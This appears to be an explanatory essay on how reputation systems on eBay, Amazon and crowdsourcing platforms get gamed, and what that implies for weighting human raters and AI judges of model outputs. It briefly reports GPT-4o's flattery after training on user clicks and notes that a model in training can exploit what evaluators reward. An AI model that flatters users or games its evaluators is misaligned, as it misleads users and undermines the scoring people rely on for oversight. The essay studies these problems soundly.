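# What the gaming of online reputation systems teaches about weighting the people and programs that evaluate AI

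## How evaluators are weighted by reputation, and four ways to cheat

A reputation system records how participants behaved and uses the record to decide how far to trust them. The best-known examples developed with the web. Buyers on eBay rate sellers. Amazon customers review products and mark other customers' reviews as helpful. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, turns votes on a member's posts into points, and members with enough points gain powers over other members' posts. Wikipedia keeps no such score, but its editors read through a candidate's past edits before they agree to make that person an administrator. A good record on any of these sites benefits its owner, and people have found ways to fake or buy one.

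People who build AI systems face a similar problem, because the people and programs that judge a model's answers differ in skill and sometimes in honesty. One remedy is to multiply each evaluator's judgement by a reputation weight, a number that depends on that evaluator's record. The history of eBay and Wikipedia bears on how well this can work, because people on those platforms learned to acquire similar reputations dishonestly.

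### Who evaluates AI outputs, and what the scores decide

An evaluator is any person or program that scores an AI output. Some human raters are paid, such as those recruited by companies like Appen to label and compare text. Others volunteer, such as visitors to LMArena, a public website where people see two anonymous models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-down button is also an unpaid, unscreened rater.

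The rest are automated verifiers, programs that do the scoring. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several typical ones. Exact match checks that the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer. A mathematics checker accepts any expression equivalent to the right one. A code verifier runs the program against test cases, called unit tests, and accepts it only if it passes them all. Where wording varies too much for such checks, the paper uses an AI judge. This second language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the question, the reference answer and the new answer and replies yes or no. Many developers also use a reward model, which they train on past human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

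The scores go into public rankings of models and into training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, evaluators score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually combine several sources of scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the set of these reward signals and their relative weighting shape how the finished model behaves.

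OpenAI wrote that post after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later judged that decision wrong. Nobody cheated, but both the training and the release depended on how much weight one group of evaluators had relative to another, and OpenAI does not describe basing either weight on the evaluators' track records.

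Reputation weights are easy to confuse with another kind of weight used in training. An AI judge often marks a response against a rubric, a list of criteria that each have a weight, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial questions this way. In their basic formula, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. These weights reflect how much each criterion matters and would stay the same if a much worse judge did the marking.

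### Where a reputation weight comes from

The most direct source is a known-answer test, an item whose correct answer is already known, mixed unannounced into the evaluator's work. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on the engineering blog of the medical-AI company Qure.ai, compares this to mystery shopping, in which staff who can't tell the inspector from an ordinary customer have a reason to treat everyone well.

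Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes how such tests run commercially. The customer sets an entry quiz and a minimum accuracy. Contributors who pass move on to real work, which includes further test questions at an interval the customer chooses. Anyone whose accuracy falls below the minimum is removed from the job, and the customer can discard their work. The customer can also hide the answers so that contributors never learn which items were tests, which helps if they might be sharing test questions. The answer key may itself be wrong, so contributors can contest a question. If the customer then corrects or disables it, Appen recalculates their scores and readmits people who had failed because of it.

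Appen uses the resulting trust score as a weight. *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* explains that Appen adds up the trust scores of the contributors who chose each answer, divides by the total for all contributors, and takes the answer with the largest share. Appen's *Guide to: Dynamic Judgments in Quality Flow* gives the example of a job in which three contributors classify animals. Two have trust scores of 100 and the third has 66.67, for a total of 266.67. When the two with 100 choose "reptile" and the third chooses "amphibian", confidence in "reptile" is 200/266.67, or 0.75. This is above the job's threshold of 0.65, so the item closes. On another item, one of the top scorers chooses "fish" and the other two contributors choose "bird". "Bird" also has a two-to-one majority, but its confidence is only 166.67/266.67, or 0.63, so the system keeps the item open for another opinion.

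Known answers cost money because somebody has to supply them, and for many questions, such as which of two poems is better, nobody can. Agreement with other evaluators can then replace the known answers. The crude measure is the percentage of items on which an evaluator matches the group. In the example in Appen's *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)*, a contributor who matches the group on four items out of six scores 67%.

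The refined version dates from 1979. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* shows how to estimate how often individual clinicians err when nobody has the patient's true answer. The data came from five anaesthetists who used a standard form to judge the fitness of 45 patients for surgery. One of the five judged the whole set three times, several weeks apart. R Documentation's *anesthesia* page still offers the data for practice.

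The method starts with the majority answer to each question as a provisional key and scores every evaluator against it. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to evaluators who scored well, which produces a new key. It keeps rescoring and recounting until the key and the scores stop changing. In the full model, the key consists of probabilities, so an item can count as 80% likely to be a yes. The model also gives each evaluator a separate error rate for each possible true answer, which distinguishes a doctor who passes everyone as fit from one who errs in both directions.

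*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to train computer programs from several radiologists' readings of scans. The paper explains that a majority vote gives the wrong answer when one expert is outnumbered by novices who all make the same mistake. The method can identify the expert from the other cases and correct this one, but it can also fail. It starts from the majority's answers and is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, the best solution near its starting point, so raters who make the same mistakes often enough can be rated as the experts.

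Every score based on agreement has that weakness. As *How Do You Grade the Graders?* points out, three people who mishear a muffled word in the same way agree perfectly. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that its own model for panels of AI judges estimates reliability relative to the panel's own ranking and does not measure objective correctness. The gain over treating everyone equally can also be small. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), four language models scored one another's answers and picked the best. The average result was 67.4 with plain averaging and 67.8 with an adapted Dawid–Skene model.

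An evaluator's weight may also depend on what other evaluators think of them. In the model in *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a set of judges estimate each expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert, and assign weights accordingly. Xu and colleagues describe a similar method for ranking language models, in which a model's judgments get more weight if it wins more comparisons. It is hard to decide whose opinions of others should count. Accounts in a ring can raise one another's reputations by vouching for each other, and theorists have proved limits on how well any rule can resist this.

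The last source of reputation is length of service, measured by the age of the account or the number of tasks it has completed. This is the easiest source to measure and the least informative, since a person can be wrong for ten years. The one good argument for using it is that luck has less effect on a long record.

### The best weight for yes/no questions

How much more a good evaluator should count than a mediocre one has an exact answer in one simple setting. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. Suppose that evaluators answer yes/no questions, that each is right with a known probability $p$, that they err independently of one another, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Then the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is a weighted vote, and the weight is the logarithm of the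 odds that the evaluator is right:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater with $p = 0.9$ has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A rater with $p = 0.6$ has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.405. Five of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the stronger rater outvotes them, but six have 2.43 and win. The weight is the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms lets us add them instead. Five weaker raters who agree have combined odds of about 7.6 to 1, which is less than 9 to 1, and a sixth raises the odds to about 11.4 to 1.

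The improvement over equal votes can be large. Suppose a panel has one rater with accuracy 0.9 and five with accuracy 0.6. With equal votes and a coin toss for ties, the panel is right about 77% of the time. With log-odds weights it is right 90% of the time, because the strong rater wins every disagreement. Six of the weaker raters could overrule the strong one, but only if all six agreed, which is rare. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the panel's chance of error is small exactly when the sum of $(p - \tfrac12)\,w$ over its members is large. By that measure, it takes about 22 raters with accuracy 0.6 to add as much as one with accuracy 0.9.

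Appen's formula uses the raw trust score, which is a very different rule. The table compares both rules and a cautious weight, accuracy minus one half, that Berend and Kontorovich analyse for evaluators with very short records.

| | Log-odds weight | Accuracy minus ½ | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who guesses (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rater at 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rater at 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
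| Rater at 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Agreeing raters at 0.6 needed to overrule one at 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

If votes are weighted by raw accuracy, a rater who flips coins gets more than half the weight of a very good one. Requiring a minimum accuracy to stay in the job limits the damage by removing coin-flippers before the vote. Weighting by raw accuracy also limits how much a cheater can gain from a single account, because no account can get much more weight than the others.

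In practice nobody knows $p$, and the weight has to come from a record. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is then best for every possible set of true accuracies, and that simply putting the observed accuracy into the formula gives infinite weight to anyone with a perfect score, even a score of one out of one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weighting panels of AI judges, uses a version that avoids this. It amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record:

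$$w = \ln\frac{\text{right}+1}{\text{wrong}+1}$$

An evaluator who is right nine times out of ten now gets a weight of 1.61, and one who is right ninety times out of a hundred gets 2.11. A newcomer with no record gets zero. Length of service rightly counts here, because a longer record justifies more trust at the same accuracy.

Weights can also be negative. A rater who is right one time in ten has a weight of −2.20, so the rule counts that rater's yes as strong evidence for no. Li shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70%. An evaluator who lies constantly, and whose record shows it, is therefore harmless or even useful, and the danger comes from liars with good records.

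Suppose the owner of the 0.9 account earned that figure honestly and now starts to lie, or sells the account to somebody who does. The account keeps its weight of 2.20, so it still wins every disagreement on the panel of six. If it votes for the wrong answer every time, the panel is wrong every time, whereas with equal votes the panel would still be right about 51% of the time. While the strong rater was honest, weighting had raised the panel's accuracy from 77% to 90%.

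A rater who starts lying does lose weight, but slowly. Someone with ninety right out of a hundred has to fail eighty more known-answer tests before Li's formula reduces their weight to zero. If one item in ten is a test, that takes about eight hundred items. A liar keeps more weight by reversing only one honest answer in twenty, on the questions that matter to whoever is paying. This lowers true accuracy from 0.9 to 0.86 and the weight from 2.20 to 1.82, so it still takes five raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the account. If the liar can recognise the tests and answers them honestly, the weight never falls.

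### Four ways to cheat

Fake reviews are ratings from people who never had the experience they describe, or who were paid for their verdict. Cheats use them to inflate a product's score or damage a rival's. The reviews often come from fake accounts, which one party runs so that they look like independent people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and Wikipedia's editors call the accounts sockpuppets.

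Feedback extortion means demanding money or favours from someone by threatening them with a bad rating or other damage to their record. If the victim gives in, the extortioner gets the money or favours and the bad rating never appears, so the public record has no trace of the extortion.

In reputation farming, someone builds a good record through easy or empty activity in order to use or sell the trust it brings. The farmer profits from the gap between the effort the record took and the influence it gives, because a weight of 2.20 counts the same whether it came from hard questions or trivial ones.

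Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under Li's formula, a rater who has been right three times out of ten has a weight of −0.69 and a newcomer has a weight of zero, so the rater can raise their weight just by changing names. Any system that treats newcomers better than known offenders has this problem, but one that treats them equally badly will have trouble recruiting.

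A defence against one kind of cheater may do nothing about another. The cheater may be the party being rated, such as a seller who buys praise or a developer who wants a model to climb a ranking. A model in training can do something similar without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever the evaluators score highly. GPT-4o's flattery came about roughly in this way. The cheater may also be the evaluator, such as a buyer who threatens a seller, or a paid rater who clicks at random to get through more items per hour. Or it may be an outsider, such as a broker who farms accounts and sells them. Known-answer tests catch the random clicker quite well, but they don't help a seller who is being threatened, and they mislead the customer when a rater passes them honestly and then rents out the login.

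### What weighting takes for granted

Reputation weights rest on three assumptions, and each of the four kinds of cheating works by breaking at least one of them.

Stable identity means that the person using an account is the one who built its record and cannot shed that record. When an account is sold, the buyer takes over a record that someone else built. Whitewashing lets a person shed a bad record by opening a new account. The log-odds formula has no term for either practice.

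The formula assumes that evaluators make errors independently. Of its two simplifying conditions, Berend and Kontorovich regard only this one as truly restrictive, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies it as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model too. If one person with an accuracy of 0.6 votes through six accounts, the rule computes odds of 11.4 to 1 from evidence that is worth 1.5 to 1. Correlated errors, which are mistakes that several evaluators make on the same items, can inflate the odds in a similar way without any fraud. Raykar and colleagues concede that radiologists' labels are not independent, since almost all radiologists spot an advanced cancer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent voters.

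The last assumption is that a record predicts future conduct. This can fail because skill varies with the task. Raykar and colleagues treat a radiologist's accuracy as the same for every scan, but admit in a footnote that this is not entirely true, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. Similarly, a rater who did well on easy test questions may do badly on hard ones. The assumption can also fail because motives change with the stakes, and more test questions of the same kind will not help much with that. A seller with a thousand honest five-dollar sales has had little reason to cheat on any of them, so the record contains no evidence about what that seller will do with a five-thousand-dollar order.

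## eBay: how retaliation distorted ratings, and what eBay changed

eBay introduced ratings in 1996, and at first any member could rate any other. From 2000 it accepted ratings only from the buyer and the seller in a completed sale. Each could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating with a short comment, and eBay published it immediately. A member's feedback score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, with each trading partner counted once. From 2003 eBay also showed the percentage of ratings that were positive.

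Buyers took most of the risk, because they paid before the seller shipped anything. But a bad rating could hurt a buyer too. eBay combined the ratings people earned as buyers and as sellers into one score, and many members traded in both roles. Sellers could also turn away buyers with poor records. A buyer who gave a seller a bad rating over a broken camera therefore risked retaliation, a bad rating in return.

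### How retaliation appears in the data

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Much of this coordination was harmless courtesy. After a smooth sale, sellers often told buyers they had left a positive rating, or would once the buyer did, and these exchanges put good trades on record.

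The order of the ratings gives stronger reason to suspect retaliation. When both sides rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 if the seller rated second, but only 0.35 if the buyer did (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement). Shared annoyance over a bad sale would not by itself make the order matter. Part of the difference may be innocent, because a seller who rates as soon as the payment arrives cannot know whether the parcel will please the buyer.

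The timing of the ratings is stronger evidence of retaliation. In more than 85% of the sales where both sides left a bad rating, the seller rated second. Sellers who answered a bad rating with one of their own typically did so within a day, but they took about three days to respond to a good rating. Unhappy buyers seem to have understood the risk of rating first. When the buyer left a bad rating and the seller left a good one, the buyer had rated second more than 70% of the time.

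Retaliation was rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the sales in which both sides left ratings. Fear of it probably did more damage, by discouraging buyers from complaining. Two-thirds of eBay members with any ratings had a perfect record, and in a sample from eBay's American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. But Dellarocas and Wood, in a 2008 study that Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that about 21% of sales left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied, based partly on the sales that nobody rated. Fear may not explain the whole gap, because mildly disappointed buyers may not bother to complain.

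### Two possible repairs

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels compared two proposals while advising eBay on a redesign. The first was to hide each rating until both sides had rated or a deadline had passed, so that a seller could not see the buyer's rating before choosing their own. The drawbacks were that sellers could no longer coax a positive rating out of a buyer by giving one first, and that a dishonest seller could delay a bad rating's publication by not rating the buyer before the deadline.

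The second proposal kept the public ratings and added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give and sellers would see only as an average. The risk was that buyers who feared retaliation would leave a polite public rating and an honest anonymous one, so newcomers would see two conflicting scores.

Some markets already hid ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian market, 71% of buyers still left a rating, and 18.7% of those ratings were bad, more than ten times the American figure. But Brazil's postal service, payment methods and rating customs may also have differed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, allows a cleaner comparison because it switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The switch clearly weakened the link between the two sides' ratings, whose correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But the average rating did not change significantly, and programmers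 received fewer ratings than before. RentACoder therefore gives little reason to expect that hiding ratings would produce as much criticism as was seen in Brazil.

To compare the proposals under equal conditions, Bolton and colleagues set up a laboratory market with 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for one seller's item. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality from 0 to 100%. Higher quality cost the seller more but was worth more to the buyer. The buyer and seller could then each pay a small fee to rate the other. Because payment was automatic, buyers could do nothing to deserve a bad rating, so any they received was retaliation. Students took turns as buyers and sellers, so everyone had a reason to protect their score.

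| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus detailed seller ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in which the buyer rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sales in which the seller rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Efficiency compared with open ratings | – | +16%, not significant | +27%, significant |

Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that the students achieved, which was 47% with open ratings. Both repairs made a good score more informative, mainly because buyers became stricter about mediocre goods. They had already punished terrible ones under open ratings. The experiment had only eight independent groups for each version, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 16%. The stronger argument for detailed seller ratings was that people kept leaving ratings almost as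 often as before.

### Anonymous ratings in 2007 and a ban in 2008

eBay chose the detailed seller ratings and introduced them in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay showed only averages over the previous twelve months, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell who had given which stars.

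As expected, some buyers criticized sellers only in the anonymous star ratings. About 15% of buyers whose stars averaged one, the minimum, still gave the seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who gave equally low stars and a negative public rating. The new star ratings protected buyers who hid their opinion in public, but the public ratings hardly changed.

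Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard*, show how common retaliation remained, using eBay's records of every sale in its electronics category from July 2007 to July 2009. Before the next rule change, sellers answered 37% of neutral or negative ratings with a bad rating of their own, but only 0.04% of positive ones. Among sellers who replied to a bad rating, about 88% left a bad one. Among sellers who rated first and later received a bad rating, only 8% had rated the buyer badly. Both groups had made sales that displeased the buyer, so difficult customers are unlikely to explain the difference.

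In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers would no longer be able to leave neutral or negative ratings for buyers. According to *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016), eBay said that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did, and that such a rating was the final straw for many buyers. The change took effect in May.

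Once sellers could no longer retaliate, buyers at first left more negative ratings, probably because some sellers had not yet adjusted. But over the longer period that Hui and colleagues studied, the share of negative ratings fell by half. Very low star ratings fell by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. Those two declines matter because the ban had not changed the rules for star ratings or disputes.

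### Did sellers improve, or did bad sellers leave?

Klein and colleagues credit the improvement to sellers' effort. In May 2007 they selected about 15,000 eBay users from people selling in five categories, and they collected these users' public profiles repeatedly until July 2009. They measured conduct by the detailed seller ratings, because buyers could give those without fear of retaliation even before the ban. Each published average covered twelve months, so in the months after the ban it mixed old and new ratings. They calculated the share of each seller's ratings given after the ban and estimated how much the average rose as that share grew.

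Klein and colleagues compared each seller only with the same seller's earlier record. After the ban, the average rose from 4.706 to 4.764 stars. Sellers' averages were so close together that this small rise corresponds to moving from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been in the lower half improved by 0.090 stars, nearly three times as much as the others. Sellers did not leave at a significantly higher rate. The researchers also read 470 negative comments from before the ban and found that buyers complained mostly about poor communication or items that never arrived. They argue that sellers could easily fix most of these problems, and so chose to improve rather than leave.

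Hui and colleagues reach a different conclusion by looking at the market as a whole. Let $\theta_j$ be the share of seller $j$'s sales that go badly and $q_j$ that seller's share of all sales. The market's overall rate of bad sales is then $\sum_j \theta_j q_j$. With primes marking the values after the ban, the change in that rate splits into two parts:

$$\sum_j \theta'_j q'_j-\sum_j \theta_j q_j=\sum_j \theta_j(q'_j-q_j)+\sum_j q'_j(\theta'_j-\theta_j)$$

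The first part is the effect of trade moving between sellers, and the second is the effect of sellers changing their conduct.

Their worked example has two sellers. The worse one disappoints 10% of buyers and makes 40% of sales, and the better one disappoints 5% and makes 60%, so 7% of all sales go badly. Afterwards the worse seller still disappoints 10% of buyers but makes only 20% of sales, while the better one disappoints 1% and makes 80%, so 2.8% of all sales go badly. If only the market shares had changed, the rate would have fallen to 6%, which is 24% of the improvement. If only conduct had changed, it would have fallen to 4.6%, which leaves 43% of the improvement for the change in market shares. Both calculations are legitimate, so the method attributes between 24% and 43% of the improvement to market shares.

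Using the real data, Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to worse sellers leaving or shrinking, depending on how they order the calculation and measure a bad sale.

The samples explain part of the disagreement. Klein and colleagues followed sellers who had been on eBay for at least a year by the time of the ban, and such sellers are less likely to quit than newcomers. Hui and colleagues had data on every seller in the category. They also counted declines in sellers' sales, because many people who stop selling for a living still sell an old phone now and then and so never appear to leave.

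Klein and colleagues found no shrinkage among poorly rated sellers, but they measured it with a twelve-month count of ratings, which reacts slowly to a fall in sales. Their estimate for departures is also imprecise. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the ban, and that rate could have risen by up to a third within the margin of error. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein's data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to the loss or shrinkage of worse sellers.

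Their method also has a weakness, because it assumes that, without the ban, each seller's conduct and market share would have stayed as they were in the previous three months. Hui and colleagues also tried forecasting both from the previous year's trends, and this mostly attributed even more of the improvement to worse sellers' loss of market share. Neither team could compare eBay with a similar market that had no ban, and eBay made other changes in 2008, during a recession. Still, the two findings are compatible. Individual sellers improved, and trade also moved away from the worst ones, which comparing each seller with their own past cannot detect.

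### Why letting people withdraw ratings made things worse

From 2004 to 2008, eBay let a buyer and seller cancel their ratings of each other if both agreed. The policy was meant to encourage sellers to resolve complaints, but it also gave them another reason to retaliate. In 2007 the online columnist Frank Fortunato advised sellers to answer a negative rating with one of their own before telephoning the buyer, because their rating would give them leverage.

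Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that many sellers behaved this way in eBay data from June 2007. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked to cancel the ratings in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had not replied. The retaliators' requests succeeded no more often than those of other sellers.

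A laboratory experiment with 248 people shows how the option could still do harm. In one version, the buyer decided whether to pay while the seller decided what quality to send, and then they rated each other. Each had a second chance to pay or to improve the quality. In some groups, they could then agree to turn all negative ratings into positive ones. If both had received a negative rating, both gained by agreeing, whoever had cheated. A cheat therefore had good reason to give an honest partner a negative rating, so that the partner would also gain from agreeing.

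When people had the option, buyers initially paid 57% of the time, compared with 80% without it, and sellers' average initial quality was 33% instead of 43%. Both sides left negative ratings in 47% of trades, compared with 14% without the option. Most of those ratings later disappeared, and the final mix of positive and negative ratings looked almost the same as in groups without the option. That overall mix hid the fact that sellers who delivered less than 40% quality ended up with a positive rating 48% of the time, compared with 2% without the option.

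Sellers used the second chance to make up some of the lost quality, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who had paid also limited the damage, because they often refused to cancel a negative rating unless the seller improved the quality, even when this left them with an undeserved negative rating. This may be why eBay sellers had so little success with retaliation.

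In the experiment's markets where only buyers gave ratings, the withdrawal option had little effect, because sellers could offer only better goods in exchange for the removal of a negative rating. eBay abolished mutual withdrawal in 2008. It later let sellers ask buyers to revise their ratings, but allowed at most five requests for every thousand ratings received.

### When buyers make the threats

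The 2008 ban stopped sellers from threatening buyers with bad ratings, but buyers could still threaten sellers. The current Australian version of eBay's *Feedback policy* gives the example of a buyer who pays for a camera and then demands a free memory card and case, threatening a negative rating if the seller refuses. eBay calls this feedback extortion and removes the rating if the buyer leaves it.

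Nobody seems to know how common such threats are. Bolton and colleagues found mentions of them in surveys, online forums and sellers' conferences, but little quantitative evidence. Ratings cannot provide that evidence because successful threats do not show up in them.

eBay requires factual evidence before it removes a rating, which suits written threats better than hints or telephone calls. Some of its other rules help without requiring proof of the buyer's motive. eBay removes a complaint about late delivery if tracking shows that the parcel arrived on time, and a complaint about a stain if the listing mentioned it. It also says that negative ratings do not affect its own assessment of a seller's performance. This limits what a threat can do, although future buyers will still see the rating.

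Removal rules can also be too generous to sellers, because dishonest sellers will try to use them to remove accurate complaints. eBay used to remove bad ratings automatically when a seller had offered free returns and given a refund, or had deducted money because an item came back used or damaged. It stopped doing so in Britain and the United States in 2025 and in Australia in May 2026, citing regulations against practices that could appear to suppress negative feedback. *Other Shoe Drops On eBay Automatic Positive Feedback* (Morton, 2025) reports that American sellers feared the change would encourage extortion. Both concerns are reasonable, because a refund does not prove that the buyer's experience was good, and a buyer who damages an item can still lie about it.

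### Automatic positive ratings

After the 2008 ban, buyers of electronics left ratings in 62% of sales, down from 68%. Hui and colleagues suggest that sellers stopped pressing buyers for ratings, and that a positive rating in return was worth less once buyers could receive no other kind. By 2025 only about one buyer in three left a rating, according to an eBay statement in Value Added Resource's *New eBay Seller Protections Coming Soon* (2025).

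eBay's answer was to write ratings itself. After a trial with new British sellers, it extended automatic positive ratings to other sellers in Britain in April 2025 and to the United States that September. It announced the same change for March 2026 in Australia, in eBay's *Get recognised for great service*, and in Canada, in eBay's *Trust and protections*. A sale qualifies if tracking shows that the item arrived on time, the buyer has reported no problem and the buyer has not left a rating. Under the British rules in eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, the rating appears seven days after delivery and counts towards both the seller's score and the percentage of positive ratings. If the buyer later leaves a rating, it replaces the automatic one.

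An automatic rating confirms that a parcel arrived on time, but not that the item was any good. Adding such ratings also makes sellers look more alike. Suppose two sellers have each made 300 sales and received 100 ratings from buyers, 97% positive for one and 90% for the other. If eBay adds 180 automatic positive ratings to each record, the figures become 98.9% and 96.4%, and the gap shrinks from seven points to two and a half.

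The automatic ratings also count silence as approval, though it may be a bad sign. Hui and colleagues found that buyers who neither left a rating nor complained were the most likely to stop buying on eBay. Some of them may have been occasional shoppers, but an experiment on eBay suggests that silence is useful evidence. *An eBay experiment found seller feedback could do more when buyers left* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used a measure of sellers' records that counts every sale, including those that nobody rated. When search results gave extra weight to sellers who did well on this measure, buyers made better purchases and were more likely to return.

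Suppose two sellers each have 300 buyers and no negative ratings, but 200 of the first seller's buyers left positive ratings and only 100 of the second's did. Both sellers have 100% positive ratings in public. If we divide positive ratings by all sales, the first seller gets 67% and the second 33%. Automatic ratings would leave their public scores almost the same. eBay can still tell the sellers apart because it knows which ratings it wrote, but a shopper who looks only at the score cannot.

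### Building a record with penny sales

Reputation farming was cheap on eBay. Brown and Morgan (2006) described a market for feedback, in which people sold nearly worthless items for pennies so that both sides could collect positive ratings. A one-cent sale added as much to the score as the sale of a laptop. eBay counted each trading partner only once, which stopped two friends from endlessly raising each other's scores, but did not stop a farmer from trading with many strangers or fake accounts. A farmer could also start by buying cheap items, because ratings earned as a buyer counted towards the same score.

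In 2007 eBay began showing the item's title and price beside the comments that a seller received, so a careful buyer could spot a seller whose ratings came from trivial sales. But few buyers were likely to look, since Hui and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of buyers who opened a listing visited the seller's page. Weighting each rating by the item's price would make farming ratings more expensive, but sellers who trade with their own fake accounts get their money back and lose only eBay's fees.

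Automatic ratings may make farming even easier. A seller farming ratings used to need buyers to leave them. Now a cheap item that arrives on time can earn a positive rating even if the buyer does nothing, and the main cost is the tracked postage.

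## Amazon: bought reviews and the search for them

Amazon's customers rate products from one to five stars. Sellers do not rate customers, so they cannot retaliate as sellers on eBay did, but they can pay for praise. Customers may review products they bought elsewhere, so Amazon adds a "Verified Purchase" label when its records show that the reviewer bought the product on Amazon at an ordinary price. The label is supposed to exclude people who have never owned the product.

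### How a seller buys a review

The best evidence on this trade comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), in which He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio watched sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review".

A seller posts a picture of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews", and interested members reply by private message. To avoid alerting Amazon, the seller sends keywords and a photo instead of a link. The reviewer uses these to find the product on Amazon and pays the full price. Sellers usually ask the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, and most sellers also cover the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer an average of $6.24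 on top of the refund.

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label does not identify bought reviews, because the reviewer really does buy the product on Amazon. The seller then refunds the reviewer through PayPal, where Amazon cannot see it. When a seller began recruiting reviewers, the share of the product's reviews with the label rose by about two percentage points. Of the reviews Amazon later deleted, 98% had the label, compared with 96% of those it kept.

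The label does make a fake review more expensive, because the seller gives away a product and still pays Amazon's commission. He and colleagues calculate how many extra sales a review must bring in to pay for itself:

$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda+\tau+f+c}{\lambda-c}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, $\tau$ is sales tax (about 6.6%), $f$ is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and $c$ is Amazon's commission (usually 8% or 15%). For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, with an 8% commission, one fake review costs the seller $15 for the product and about $4.40 in tax and fees. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers this cost after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, a genuine sale earns only $3 and the seller needs 8.1 sales.

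At a given price, buying reviews therefore suits the seller who makes the product most cheaply, who is often the seller of the worse product. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but it helps explain why He and colleagues saw sellers buying praise for themselves and never criticism of a rival. To buy a fake complaint, a seller would have to pay full price for the rival's product.

### What the reviews did for ratings and sales

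From March to October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active Facebook groups on a typical day. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, though many people belonged to several groups and many sellers posted in more than one. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and used the sellers' keywords to find the products on Amazon, about 1,500 in all. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, price, sales rank and position in search results, and collected reviews of 2,714 competing products for comparison. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess which reviews were fake. This team knew which products' sellers had sought fake reviews, although not which individual reviews they had paid for.

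Sellers mostly bought reviews for products that already had some. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon, and the median product was about five months old, with 45 reviews. The average rating was already 4.4 stars, slightly above that of competitors, though earlier bought reviews may have inflated it. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

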